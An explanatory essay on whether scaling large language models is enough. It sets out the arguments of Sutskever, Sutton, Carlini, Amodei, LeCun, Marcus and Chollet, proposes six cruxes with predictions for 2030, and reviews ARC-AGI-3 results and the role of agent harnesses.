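# What would settle the dispute over large language models: scaling to 2030 and tests of world models, self-representation, absurd premises, proofs and hypotheses

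## How language models are built and what people dispute about them

A large language model is a neural network that predicts how text continues. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google train these models on enormous amounts of human writing and use them to build chatbots, coding assistants and research tools. Some researchers think the models will match a person's intellectual abilities if they are given more computation, data and training. Others think the models lack something that no amount of scaling will provide, such as a coherent understanding of how the world works.

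### From predicting text to solving problems

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words, parts of words or single characters. Given a sequence of tokens, it outputs a probability for every token that could come next. In *Talking About Large Language Models*, the computer scientist Murray Shanahan (2022) used the fragment "The first person to walk on the Moon was". A good model puts most of the probability on "Neil". A surrounding program picks that token, adds it to the text and runs the model again, which now gives the highest probability to "Armstrong". Repeating this step can produce an answer, an essay or a page of code. Shanahan's point was that the model computes only which words are likely to follow the fragment in human writing, even though the user wants to know who first walked on the Moon. The same computation completes "Twinkle twinkle" with "little star", where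 the only relevant fact is how the rhyme goes.

The network consists of many layers of simple units, joined by connections whose strengths can be adjusted. These strengths are called weights or parameters, and large models have hundreds of billions of them or more. In the first stage of training, pretraining, an algorithm runs the network on a stretch of real text, compares its prediction with the token that actually came next, and adjusts the weights slightly to make that token more likely. It repeats this over billions or trillions of examples. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by an international group of experts, pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. The network picks up whatever regularities help it predict,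 without anyone writing in the rules of grammar or a list of facts.

People already dispute which regularities those are. Human writing often describes events, actions and their consequences, so a network that predicts it well may have to learn a good deal about what leads to what. Zhu (2026) makes this argument in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, but adds that a network can predict plausible sequences without accurately representing an action's effects, especially when someone intervenes in an unfamiliar way or the prediction has to run many steps ahead.

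Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text but has no particular tendency to be helpful. Given a question, it may continue with five more questions, because lists of questions are common in human writing. Developers therefore train it further on examples of good answers and with reinforcement learning, in which the model produces an output, receives a reward or a penalty, and training adjusts its weights to make rewarded outputs more likely. In one version, the reward reflects what human raters prefer. The version most relevant to this dispute uses tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics and programming problems. A computer checks the model's result, and training strengthens whatever led to correct results.

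This further training changes what "it only predicts the next word" can mean. Shanahan maintained in 2022 that his description also covered models trained this way, and it does cover how they operate, since they still take in tokens and output probabilities. But the probabilities no longer estimate how a human text would continue. Training has shifted them towards continuations that earned a reward, and a computer can reward a correct solution that no person ever wrote down.

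Developers also let models compute for longer before they answer. A reasoning model is trained to write out useful intermediate steps, its "chain of thought", before answering. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* illustrates the difference with a riddle about something dark in the morning light that lives up high until it is ground and sits dry until it is drowned. A model without the intermediate steps answered "a sugar cube", explaining that a white cube looks dark once it is in the coffee. A reasoning model listed a pencil, coffee beans and a candle, compared each with the clues, and settled on a coffee bean. The extra steps require more computation for every answer, and they can be repetitive or irrelevant.

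The last ingredient lies outside the network. *Agentic Large Language Models*, a graduate textbook from Leiden University (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026), describes an agent as a language model plus a "harness" of ordinary code. The harness writes the prompt, reads the output, runs any tool the output calls for (a web search, a program, a proof checker), feeds the result back in and repeats the cycle without a person guiding each round. It can also store notes for later, whereas the bare model has only its weights and the text it is currently processing, called the context window. Several agents can work as a team, with one drafting and another checking. Such additions can make a large difference. In the cooperative card game Hanabi, according to the textbook, models failed to coordinate until researchers added explicit steps for reasoning and verification, after which they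 played reasonably well.

### One name for two things

People now use "language model" for both the bare model (the trained network alone) and the whole system they interact with. For example, GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat interface, web access and filters. Shanahan complained about this double usage in 2022, and it has spread since.

Even the simplest chatbot is more than a language model. In the early designs that Shanahan described, the system placed a hidden passage before the user's question. The passage introduced a conversation between a human and a knowledgeable assistant and gave a few sample questions with their answers. If the user then asked which country lies south of Rwanda, the most likely continuation of the text was an answer, so what looked like an assistant came partly from the network and partly from the hidden passage.

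Shanahan's own paper claimed that a bare model does not "really" know anything, because all it does is predict sequences. Readers mixed up the two senses and quoted this as a verdict on chatbots in general. *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (Shanahan, 2024) rejects that reading and describes a series of increasingly capable systems. The series starts with the bare model, which does nothing until someone runs it inside a larger program. Next are simple chatbots, then models that take in images, then systems that fetch web pages or run code, and finally systems that control a robot or a figure in a simulated world. Shanahan thinks the word "belief" applies most naturally when someone changes what they say after going to look, and a simple chatbot cannot walk over to a pot and check whether it has water in it. The word needs fewer caveats for systems later in the series.

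People on both sides of the dispute rely, mostly without noticing, on the ambiguity of "language model", which can mean a bare model or a larger system built around it. "Language models cannot check their facts" is true of the bare model but false of a system with a search engine. "A language model made a discovery" may describe the combined work of a network, a search program, a proof checker and a mathematician who steered all three. If a system succeeds where the bare model fails, a believer in scaling can count it as progress, while a sceptic can answer that engineers have added the part the sceptic said was missing. Neither is being unreasonable, but the believer is judging the whole system and the sceptic is judging the bare model.

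There is no neutral rule for choosing which object to test. As van Duijn and colleagues point out, some philosophers count a notebook that a person reliably consults as part of that person's thinking, and by that standard it would be odd to insist on testing the network without its notes. The boundary between the network and its harness also moves, because developers can train the next model on agents' records of what they tried and what happened. A skill that first needed a harness can then end up in the weights.

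### What scaling means, and where the field stands

Scaling means improving models by increasing what goes into them. For about a decade that mainly meant larger training runs, with more weights, data and computation. Researchers found that prediction improves with these inputs in a regular way, which they summarise in scaling laws. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that since January 2025 improvements have come increasingly from the later stages of training and from extra computation while the model answers, and less from size alone. People now use "scaling" for all of these methods, so someone who says it has stalled may mean only pretraining, while someone who disagrees may mean reinforcement learning.

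In December 2026 the abilities of the strongest models are growing fast. They are also getting harder to measure, according to *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update from the testing organisation METR. Progress has been quickest in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer, and models remain weaker at work that calls for judgment, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Reinforcement learning is hard to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to appear, as in choosing a new direction for research. It is not yet known how far the gains on checkable tasks carry over to other work, and much of the larger dispute depends on the answer.

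### Three sorts of evidence

The most common evidence is a model's answers to test questions. In a classic test from child psychology, which van Duijn and colleagues use as their example, Maxi leaves chocolate in a blue cupboard, and someone moves it to a green one while he is away. Where will Maxi look? A tester can put this question to any system, including one whose inner workings are secret, and compare the score with that of children. But a model may correctly answer "blue" because it tracks what Maxi believes, because its training data included the story and its solution, or because it exploits some superficial pattern in how such stories go. Testers can narrow this down by changing the story, for instance by giving the cupboards transparent doors, though the evidence remains indirect.

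Researchers can also train a probe, a small classifier that reads a given fact from the network's internal activity. Here the fact would be where Maxi thinks the chocolate is, as distinct from where it really is. A successful probe suggests that the network represents Maxi's belief, but a powerful enough probe may learn to solve the task by itself, and a network may carry information that it doesn't use in its answers. To test whether the network uses the information, researchers alter the activity so that the encoded belief changes from the blue cupboard to the green one, and see whether the model now answers that Maxi will look in the green cupboard. If it does, the representation probably helps to produce the answer.

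Interventions on a model's internals give much better evidence than a test score, but there is much less of it. They require access to the weights, so most of the work concerns small models and narrow tasks. Developers of the leading models run such studies on their own networks, but outsiders have trouble repeating them. For agents that use tools, van Duijn and colleagues found almost no evidence from inside the models. This gap is a problem because many of the disputed results come from agents.

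Experts can also judge what a system produces, such as a proof, an algorithm or a hypothesis that survives an experiment, without first agreeing on what goes on in the network. A computer can check every line of a proof written in a suitable formal language. The most serious doubt about test scores is that the answers were copied from the training data, and a new result cannot have been copied whole. But someone has to establish that the result is new, and how much of it came from the model, the tools and the people involved.

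### Where the two sides part

In a 2022 survey that van Duijn and colleagues cite, about half of the researchers in language processing agreed that a model trained on text alone could understand language in some non-trivial sense. Quanta Magazine's *'World Models,' an Old Idea in AI, Mount a Comeback* reports that three prominent AI researchers, Geoffrey Hinton, Ilya Sutskever and Chris Olah, thought it obvious that language models contain a small-scale model of reality. The article favors the view that they contain "bags of heuristics", disconnected rules of thumb that work case by case. Google DeepMind and OpenAI were betting that a coherent model of the world would form by itself, given enough video, simulations and other data beyond text, while Yann LeCun, then at Meta, wanted an entirely new design. By June 2026, ABC News' *Top developers are pivoting from chatbots to physical AI* (2026)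 reported, computer scientists who saw too many limitations in language models had turned to world models as their next frontier.

Test scores cannot settle some objections. The philosopher John Searle argued in 1980 that no amount of successful behaviour proves understanding, and a person who accepts that argument can see models pass every benchmark without changing position. But most participants have made claims that evidence can support or undermine, and they disagree on six points. Each is a crux for somebody, meaning that settling it would change that person's mind about the larger question.

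1. Scaling itself. Can developers keep adding computation and data until 2030, and will the additions keep buying new abilities?
2. World models. Does a language model represent how some part of the world is and changes, and use this to predict or act? If it has only a patchwork of rules of thumb, it should break down when the situation departs from what it met in training.
3. Self-representation. Does a model hold information about what it is, what it can do and what state it is in? It could also produce fluent talk about itself merely by imitating how people talk about themselves.
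4. Absurd premises. Asked how long Neil Armstrong took to walk home from the Moon, a thinking person rejects the question. A system that merely continues text in a likely way might supply a number of days.
5. Original proofs. Can a model prove theorems that nobody has proved before, and do so with ideas that were not already lying about in the literature?
6. New hypotheses. Can a model look at puzzling observations and propose an explanation that nobody had thought of? Philosophers call this step abduction. It differs from proof in that no computer can certify the result, so somebody has to go and test it against the world.

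## The case that scaling is enough

### Predicting the culprit

The best-known argument for scaling uses a detective novel. Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist of OpenAI, made it to Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company NVIDIA, in March 2023, the day after OpenAI released GPT-4 (transcript in Thompson, *OpenAI Chief Scientist Dr Ilya Sutskever*, 2023). Suppose a model has read a long mystery up to the last page, where the detective is about to name the culprit, and has to predict the next word. A model that has learned only grammar and style can predict that a name comes next and spread its probability over the suspects. To put most of the probability on the right suspect, a model apparently has to work out, as a good reader does, who was where, who wanted what and who was lying.

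Sutskever thought the example was typical. He argued that people write about what happens, and about what they think and want, so text is "a projection of the world". A network that predicts text well therefore learns "some representation of the process that produced the text".

Pretraining penalises a model by log₂(1/p) bits, where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next. A model that has no idea which of ten suspects did it gives each a probability of 1/10, so its penalty is about 3.3 bits. For a model that has solved the case, the penalty is close to zero. The penalty for a token also measures how much space that token takes up in a file compressed using the model, so better prediction is better compression. Sutskever's intuition was that nobody can compress a huge body of text really well without extracting the "hidden secrets" behind it.

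Spelled out, the argument has four premises and a conclusion.

1. What people write depends on facts about the world and about the writers, such as who committed the murder.
2. Some words are hard to predict without working out those facts.
3. Pretraining lowers prediction error, and scaling keeps lowering it.
4. Once a network has picked up the easy patterns (spelling, grammar, stock phrases), the cheapest way to lower the error further is to represent the causes behind the text.
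5. So a network that predicts text well enough represents the world that the text is about.

Premise 4 is the weakest. Mystery writers seldom make the culprit the first person the police suspect, or someone who appears only once. A network could use such habits to do much better than one in ten without following the plot, and it might also have seen a review that gives away the ending. The name is also a single word in a book of perhaps a hundred thousand, so the 3.3 bits are tiny compared with what the network can gain by predicting the rest of the book better. A believer in scaling can answer that a network has a limited number of weights and can't store a separate trick for every novel, whereas a method for following plots works on all of them. That's a good answer, but it leaves open how much scaling it takes before tricks stop improving the network's predictions, and whether training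 then finds the causes or only better tricks.

Sutskever had some evidence for premise 4. Before GPT-1, OpenAI trained a small network to predict the next character in Amazon reviews, and found that one unit tracked whether the review was favourable, though OpenAI hadn't trained it to do that. Whether the reviewer liked the product is a cause of what the reviewer writes, so this is a small example of the premise, though the cause is much simpler than a murderer's motive. Sutskever also pointed out that models trained only on text know that red is closer to orange than to blue. On this view, facts that people learn by looking gradually get into writing. A person hears perhaps a billion words in a lifetime and needs sight to make up for having so few, while a model that trains on trillions can pick up much of the same information from text.

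Even if all this is right, a network that models people might never surpass them. When the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel raised this limit in 2023, Sutskever rejected it, arguing that a good enough model of how people think could extrapolate to what someone with far greater insight would say, even if no such person exists. Models have outdone their examples in at least one narrow case. *My Thoughts on the Future of "AI"* (Carlini, 2025) reports that language models trained on chess games between weak players went on to play better than any game in their training data. This may be because weak players blunder in different ways but agree on the sensible moves, so a model that predicts the most common move filters out many of the blunders. Filtering out blunders wouldn't give a model an idea that none of the players had.

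Sutskever no longer thinks scaling is enough. In a November 2025 interview, which Patel published as *Ilya Sutskever*, he said that the "age of scaling" had run from about 2020 to 2025, that a hundred times more scale would make a difference but not transform everything, and that models generalise "dramatically worse than people". He still described pretraining data as the world as people project it onto text. These positions are compatible because a network can represent a good deal of the world and still need far too many examples to learn each new thing. The detective argument, even if accepted in full, therefore does not show that scaling is enough.

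### The bitter lesson

A second argument comes from the history of the field. In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, concluded from seventy years of AI research that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective". He described the same pattern in several areas. Researchers build their own understanding of a problem into a program, which helps at first and is satisfying, but progress levels off, and a cruder method that can use more computation eventually overtakes it.

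The chess program that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode how people understand the game. About twenty years later, search combined with learning from self-play succeeded in Go. In a speech recognition competition in the 1970s, statistical methods beat programs built on knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract, and deep learning later relied even less on such knowledge. In computer vision, networks that learn their own features replaced hand-designed detectors of edges and shapes. Sutton attributed this pattern to computation getting steadily cheaper. He argued that over any period longer than a typical research project, the method that can use more computation wins, and he named search and learning as two methods that can.

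Believers in scaling often cite Sutton's essay, although it doesn't discuss language models. It gives them a reason to distrust claims that a model needs a built-in module for space, logic or other minds, since people made similar claims about chess and turned out to be wrong. But each of Sutton's examples has a clear measure of success, such as a won game or a correctly transcribed sentence. The examples are less informative about work whose quality nobody can judge quickly.

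Sutton also disagrees with how believers in scaling use the essay. In *Richard Sutton*, an interview Patel published in September 2025, Sutton granted that language models use massive computation, but added that they also build in lots of human knowledge, since they learn from everything people have written. Sutton expected systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them, which would be another instance of the bitter lesson. Patel objected that such learning could start from a language model. Sutton replied that in every earlier case, too, researchers could have started with human knowledge and then moved to the scalable method, but in practice they got stuck. According to Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Sutton has since co-founded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that keep learning, and puts language models at roughly a quarter of intelligence. So the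 essay is good support for learning with lots of computation, but it doesn't settle whether human text is the right thing to learn from.

### Limits that did not last

Many people have said that language models would never do some particular thing, and have then watched a later model do it. Nicholas Carlini, a computer scientist who works on the security of machine learning, was one of them, and later wrote, "I was wrong. I have changed my mind." Around 2021 Carlini was sure that predicting the next token could not produce coherent text beyond a few paragraphs, and fairly certain that it would not give a model any internal picture of the world, so that progress would stop at a simple statistical predictor. Carlini still thought of the models as toys after GPT-2, GPT-3 and a 540-billion-parameter model that could explain jokes. By 2025 they had become extremely useful in Carlini's own work.

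Carlini compares the usual sceptical argument to saying that no tower will reach the moon, even if each new one is taller than the last. Physics explains why a tower can't, but Carlini knows of no such law for language models, only limits that people have proposed and then revised. Carlini lists several that had already partly given way by March 2025. OpenAI's o3 solved abstract puzzles from fewer than four examples, at great expense, although models supposedly could not generalise from so few. A model that writes out its reasoning can take as many steps as it needs, although a network's fixed number of layers was supposed to limit how many it could take. Carlini thought the claim that models cannot produce new knowledge might hold longest, but noted that it is hard to state precisely, since most new ideas apply old ones to a different problem.

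This record is a good reason to distrust confident claims of impossibility, including one's own. It is a weaker reason to expect the next limit to fall, because people remember predictions that failed spectacularly and pay less attention to weaknesses that have lasted. Scale alone also didn't overcome every limit. Writing out the steps got round the fixed number of layers, but this was a new way of using the network that a larger network would not have supplied by itself. Someone who said in 2021 that pretraining alone would never manage long chains of reasoning may therefore have been right.

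Carlini mainly recommends having very wide error bars, and does not conclude that scaling is enough. Carlini would not have been surprised to see models outperform experts at most economically useful intellectual work within three to five years, or to see them only get cheaper and somewhat better. Carlini illustrates the second possibility with the American space programme, whose share of the federal budget rose tenfold in three years and fourfold in the next four, then halved within five. Someone extrapolating from the 1960s would have expected cities on Mars. Carlini suspects that some fundamental obstacle exists but has "no earthly idea" what it is. Carlini asks sceptics to commit now to a specific line and agree to change their minds if a model crosses it.

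### The view in 2026

The current case for scaling combines pretraining, reinforcement learning on tasks whose results a computer can check, and the use of AI to speed up AI research. Few people at the leading laboratories now claim that pretraining on more text is enough by itself.

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, holds it strongly. In February 2026, in an interview that Patel published as *Dario Amodei*, Amodei stood by a document written in 2017, "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis", which held that clever techniques matter little compared with seven things. These are the amount of computation, the quantity of data, its quality and breadth, the length of training, a training objective that keeps working at any scale, and two matters of numerical stability. Pretraining has such an objective, and Amodei thinks reinforcement learning does too. On mathematics contests and many other tasks,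 performance rises with the logarithm of training, so each tenfold increase adds about the same amount. (This is good news for anyone who can keep multiplying, and bad news for anyone who can't.)

Patel asked Amodei about Sutton's objection that nobody would need to build special exercises to teach models Excel if they really learned as people do. Amodei answered with an example from pretraining. GPT-1 was trained on a narrow body of fiction and generalised poorly to other kinds of text, whereas GPT-2 was trained on a broad sample of the web and began to generalise. Amodei expects reinforcement learning to follow the same pattern as developers extend it from contests to code to everything else. The exercises would then produce a general ability and would not have to cover every skill. Amodei conceded that it is "a genuine puzzle" why models need so much more data than people do, but guessed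 that it doesn't matter, because pretraining gives models some of what evolution gave human brains.

Amodei gave 90 percent odds that a "country of geniuses in a data center" would exist within ten years, and had a hunch, nearer fifty-fifty, that it would take one to three. Amodei's remaining doubt was about tasks that are hard to check, such as planning a mission to Mars, making a discovery like the gene-editing tool CRISPR, or writing a novel. Amodei was almost certain that models' abilities would carry over to these tasks, and said they already did to a substantial degree.

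Jakub Pachocki, who succeeded Sutskever as OpenAI's chief scientist, also credits computation with most of the progress. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) describes new algorithms as largely "discoveries along the path of scaling", because researchers with more computation tend to find more of them. This is one reply to the objection that writing out reasoning steps was a new idea and not a bigger network, since the idea came from people who were scaling. Pachocki expects jumps in capability over the next few years at least as large as the recent ones, and is alarmed enough to call for slowdowns. But Pachocki does not claim that models are becoming like people, and acknowledges that current methods improve easily measured abilities faster than others.

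There is now some evidence for the third part of the view, AI that speeds up AI research. In February, Amodei estimated that coding models sped up the work by 15 to 20 percent overall, up from perhaps 5 percent six months earlier. The benchmark PostTrainBench measures how well an AI system can improve another model by training it further. The best score rose from 9.9 percent in September 2025 to 44.7 percent by August 2026 (Clark, 2026, *Import AI 468*). The top system was an Anthropic model in a specialised harness; the same model scored 34.1 percent without it. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had an automated "research intern" and was aiming for an automated researcher by March 2028. The intern could carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, but people still directed most of the work. Fortune (2026) noted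 from the same figures that more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours had needed human help, and that researchers handed over very little high-level planning.

This third part makes the whole position harder to refute. Suppose that in 2029 an AI system invents a way for models to learn continually from experience, as Sutton wants. Amodei and Pachocki could say that scaling was enough because it produced the inventor, while Sutton could say that something was missing until the AI found it. Both would be right, so the invention wouldn't settle the dispute. The dispute is easier to settle if it is limited to what models built on today's design can do, with any new design counted separately, even if an AI invented it.

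### What believers should expect by 2030

In 2025, Sevilla and Edelman, who study AI trends at the research organisation Epoch AI, expected that by the end of the decade the largest training run would reach 10²⁹ FLOP, about a thousand times the runs of 2025, and that simple failures of reasoning would become much rarer. They also expected AI to do most of the work on one famous problem in mathematics or physics, with mathematicians guiding it. One of them would not have been surprised if AI solved the Riemann hypothesis within five years.

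Nobody has written down a full set of predictions for all six cruxes. The table fills the gaps with what the arguments above imply.

| Crux | Expected by 2030 if scaling is enough | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling | Training compute nears the 10²⁹ FLOP that Sevilla and Edelman expect, and abilities keep rising, including those that are hard to check | Developers spend the computation and scores on fresh tests level off |
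| World models | Models that predict better also contain more accurate representations, and fail less in unfamiliar situations | Prediction improves, but changed situations cause as many failures as before |
| Self-representation | Models forecast their own successes and failures well, and their self-reports follow changes made to their internal states | An outsider with the same record of past behaviour forecasts just as well |
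| Absurd premises | Models reject newly invented absurd questions about as reliably as careful people, and still answer odd but sensible ones | Each model handles the published examples while new ones keep working |
| Original proofs | Models prove important theorems with new ideas and little human steering | Successes depend on people supplying the main idea |
| New hypotheses | Models propose explanations that specialists had missed and that survive experiments | Proofs pile up while good new explanations still come from people |

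The arguments apply least directly to self-representation. A model learns from text that people wrote, mostly before the model existed, so representing its own state does little to help it predict that text. Self-representation helps more in reinforcement learning, because an agent that can tell which tasks it cannot do will waste less effort and earn more reward.

A shortage of money or electricity would delay all of this without showing that the idea was wrong. Patel objected that Amodei seemed to expect progress to split between checkable and uncheckable tasks, and that people don't improve that way. Amodei replied that if the forecast failed, it would be because models mastered all the checkable tasks but only part of that ability carried over to the rest. The last two rows therefore matter more when read together, because great success at proofs with little success at hypotheses would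 look very much like the failure Amodei described.

Language models could also keep improving and still be too unreliable to have much economic value. In 2023, Patel asked Sutskever to imagine that they had proved an economic disappointment by 2030. Sutskever thought this unlikely, but said the reason would be that people still had to double-check every answer. A model's best results don't show how often it fails, so anyone who thinks scaling is enough should also predict how often the models of 2030 will fail at tasks they can usually do.

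## The case that something is missing which scale will not supply

Sceptics disagree about what is missing. Yann LeCun, who won the Turing Award for work on neural networks, thinks text records too little of the physical world. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, thinks networks need symbolic parts that apply rules exactly. François Chollet, who devised the ARC-AGI tests, thinks people have confused having many skills with being quick to learn new ones. Experiments can count against each of these views. They can less easily count against the argument by the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller that no system can learn meaning from the form of text alone, because that argument depends largely on the definition of "meaning".

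### A four-year-old's data

LeCun compares the data that goes into a language model with what a small child sees. IT之家's *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练AI永远无法达到人类水平智能* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology site, sets out the sum. A large model trains on 20 to 30 trillion tokens, which is almost all the text publicly available on the internet. At three bytes per token, that makes 60 to 90 terabytes, or roughly 100. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the optic nerve carries about 2 megabytes a second to the brain:

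16,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 2 megabytes ≈ 115 terabytes

So the child has taken in about as much data by looking as the model gets from text. A person would need 400,000 years to read that text, according to The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT*.

LeCun concludes that training on text alone will never produce human-level AI. His calculation doesn't support this on its own, because a model that has had as much data as a four-year-old might equally have had plenty. He also has to claim that the child's data contains things that text doesn't. A child watches objects fall, roll and vanish behind other objects, and people seldom write such things down because every reader already knows them. Sutskever assumes in his detective argument that facts about the world leave traces in what people write, but LeCun thinks that many of the facts a child learns first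 leave hardly any.

The numbers are also uncertain. *Model Distillation* (Le, 2025) records an earlier version of the calculation, in which the child had seen fifty times more data than the largest models. Training sets have since doubled or tripled, but the ratio has changed mostly because the estimate for the eyes has dropped from 20 megabytes a second to 2. A forum post, *Data and “tokens” a 30 year old human “trains” on*, estimates about 159 petabytes for all the senses over thirty years, or some 168 megabytes a second, which is eighty times LeCun's current figure.

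The post calls its own figure a high estimate because most of the data would compress enormously, which is the main objection to LeCun's calculation. The eye sends nearly the same signal from one moment to the next, so a terabyte of visual data may contain much less information than a terabyte of text. LeCun's answer, in Le's notes, is that self-supervised learning needs redundancy. The network learns by predicting one part of its data from another, which it can do only if the parts are related. Pure noise doesn't compress at all, and a network can learn nothing from it. This answers the objection well, but it also undermines the calculation, because if a learner benefits from the structure in its data, counting bytes is a poor way to compare a child with a model. Children born blind also grow up to reason perfectly well without any of the 115 terabytes, though they still learn about objects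 by touching them and moving around.

If we count words instead, a language model receives far more data than a child. Frank (2023) puts a rough upper bound on the speech a child hears at a million words a month, or 60 million words by the age of five. A model trained on 20 trillion tokens has had about 300,000 times as much language. LeCun can say that children need so few words because they have already learned about the world by looking at it. But Sutskever used much the same contrast to argue that a huge amount of text can make up for not seeing, and the ratio is consistent with both explanations.

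LeCun has since acted on the argument by leaving Meta, where he had spent 12 years as chief AI scientist, and founding AMI Labs (Advanced Machine Intelligence) in Paris with a reported $1 billion in seed funding. Scientific American's *The next AI revolution could start with world models* quotes his announcement that the company wants to build systems that "understand the physical world", remember, reason and plan. LeCun thinks this takes a different kind of prediction. A language model can give a probability to every token in its vocabulary, but nobody can list every possible next frame of a video. When a camera pans across a room, the earlier frames don't determine what will come into view, and a network that has to predict each pixel produces a blurry average. LeCun's alternative, JEPA (joint embedding predictive architecture), turns a scene into an abstract description and predicts the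 next description. It can then predict that a dropped bottle will fall and perhaps splash, without predicting each droplet. LeCun says AMI's video models can already detect when something impossible happens on screen.

LeCun's examples of what AI still can't do are all physical. The Next Web reports that he points to the lack of fully self-driving cars, domestic robots, and any machine that can do what a house cat does. He grants that language models handle sequences of symbols well. Mathematics and code are sequences of symbols, so his argument gives no reason to expect language models to fail at them, and a new theorem doesn't refute it. The leading models no longer train on text alone. LeCun objects that those that also take in images turn them into tokens and mix them with text, which he says loses most of what matters. His riskier prediction is therefore that today's designs will not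 come to understand the physical world even with plenty of video. A household robot that ran on one of these designs and could tidy a kitchen it had never seen would count heavily against that prediction.

### Rules that hold everywhere

Marcus objects to how networks generalise, whatever they learn from. One of his examples from the 1990s is a small network that learns to copy binary numbers. If it trains only on even numbers, which all end in 0, it tends to answer 1110 when given 1111. The network adjusts the connections to each output digit separately, so it never learns to produce a 1 in the last place. A person who sees the same examples usually concludes that the output is the same as the input, and applies this to any number.

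Marcus thinks large language models have the same trouble on a larger scale. They do well near their training data and become unreliable further away, and more data extends the range in which they are reliable without removing the limit. In *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic*, Belle and Marcus use this to argue against the hypothesis that "scaling is all you need". They favour neuro-symbolic systems, which combine a neural network with a program that manipulates explicit facts, variables and rules. Marcus also wants these systems to have an explicit world model, a record of what exists and what state it is in, that they can consult and correct.

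The weak point in Marcus's view is the word "near". Nobody outside the laboratories knows exactly what the models trained on, so people may be tempted to decide that a question was far from the training data only after a model gets it wrong. To test the view, researchers have to say in advance which questions are far from that data.

In July 2024, two Google DeepMind systems, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry, together reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. AlphaGeometry's language model suggests an extra point or line for a diagram, and a symbolic program works out what follows. AlphaProof writes its proofs in Lean, which rejects any invalid step. Marcus (2024), in *AlphaProof, AlphaGeometry, ChatGPT, and why the future of AI is neurosymbolic*, took both as evidence for hybrid systems.

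This is partly right, because a network that gets each step right 99 times in 100 will get through a 500-step proof without a mistake less than 1 percent of the time. With a checker, it can discard the bad steps and try again. But Lean supplies no ideas, and if it were given random proofs it would just keep rejecting them. Human mathematicians also use Lean, and no one concludes from this that their brains lack a symbolic part. Success with a checker therefore shows that checking is valuable, which few people doubted, but leaves open whether the network has the insight. The same question applies to the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge produced with Claude in November 2026.

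Marcus's 2024 article also predicted that generative AI would "soon flame out", and it has not. When Jensen Huang declared on September 6, 2026 that AGI (artificial general intelligence) had arrived, Marcus answered that there were "no evidence and no definitions". Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* accepted that Huang had defined nothing, but it also criticised Marcus, who had helped to write a definition of AGI but then appealed to ten requirements from a bet. Forrester thought several of those requirements were closer to superintelligence.

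### Being skilled and learning quickly

Chollet objects that most tests measure skill, which developers can raise with enough training data. He thinks intelligence is better measured by how efficiently someone learns a new skill. His foundation, ARC Prize, accordingly defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can.

The first two ARC-AGI tests consist of puzzles on coloured grids. The test-taker sees a few grids before and after some change, works out the rule, and applies it to a new grid. The Decoder's *François Chollet on the end of scaling* reported that in 2025 GPT-4.5 scored about 10 percent where people scored over 95. Chollet (2025), in *Benchmarking Agentic Intelligence*, said that large-scale pretraining "has plateaued on true generalization". Reasoning models then did far better, but *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) said that they reasoned well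 only where their training covered the relevant knowledge. The best entry in the 2025 competition got 24 percent on ARC-AGI-2. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reported that the best entry in 2026 got 91.25 percent.

ARC-AGI-3, which ARC Prize launched in March 2026, comes closest to what Chollet wants to measure. It consists of small games on a 64-by-64 grid in up to 16 colours. The player gets a set of possible actions but isn't told the rules or the goal, so it has to try things, guess what counts as winning and plan how to get there. The score compares the number of actions a system takes on each level with the number people took, and 100 percent means finishing every level at least as efficiently as the human baseline. At launch the best model scored 0.51 percent.

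| Model | Released | Standard harness | Provider's harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 7.8% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October 2026 | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | 70.3% | 100% |

The scores come from ARC Prize's *Results* and from Faisal. In the standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. The provider's harness also keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condenses long histories. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already reported that these two settings tripled GPT-5.6's score. These settings matter more than reasoning effort. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 96.7 percent in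 OpenAI's harness with reasoning effort set to "none", well above its best score in the standard harness.

That headline is a bit unfair to the model, because the harness adds memory but no knowledge of the games. A person who forgot every thought after each move, except what they had written down, would also play worse. Still, 99.9 percent is the score of the model and harness together, and 62.7 percent is the better figure for comparing different companies' models.

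In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the sceptics at ARC Prize revise a prediction. They had expected AI to remain less efficient than people, with even a model that solved a game needing much more trial and error. Their human baseline for each level came from tests of about 500 members of the public, and was the median number of actions among those who finished the level. Astra needed fewer actions than the baseline on 96 percent of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize now thinks that once a leading model understands how a game works, it generally plays about as efficiently as people do.

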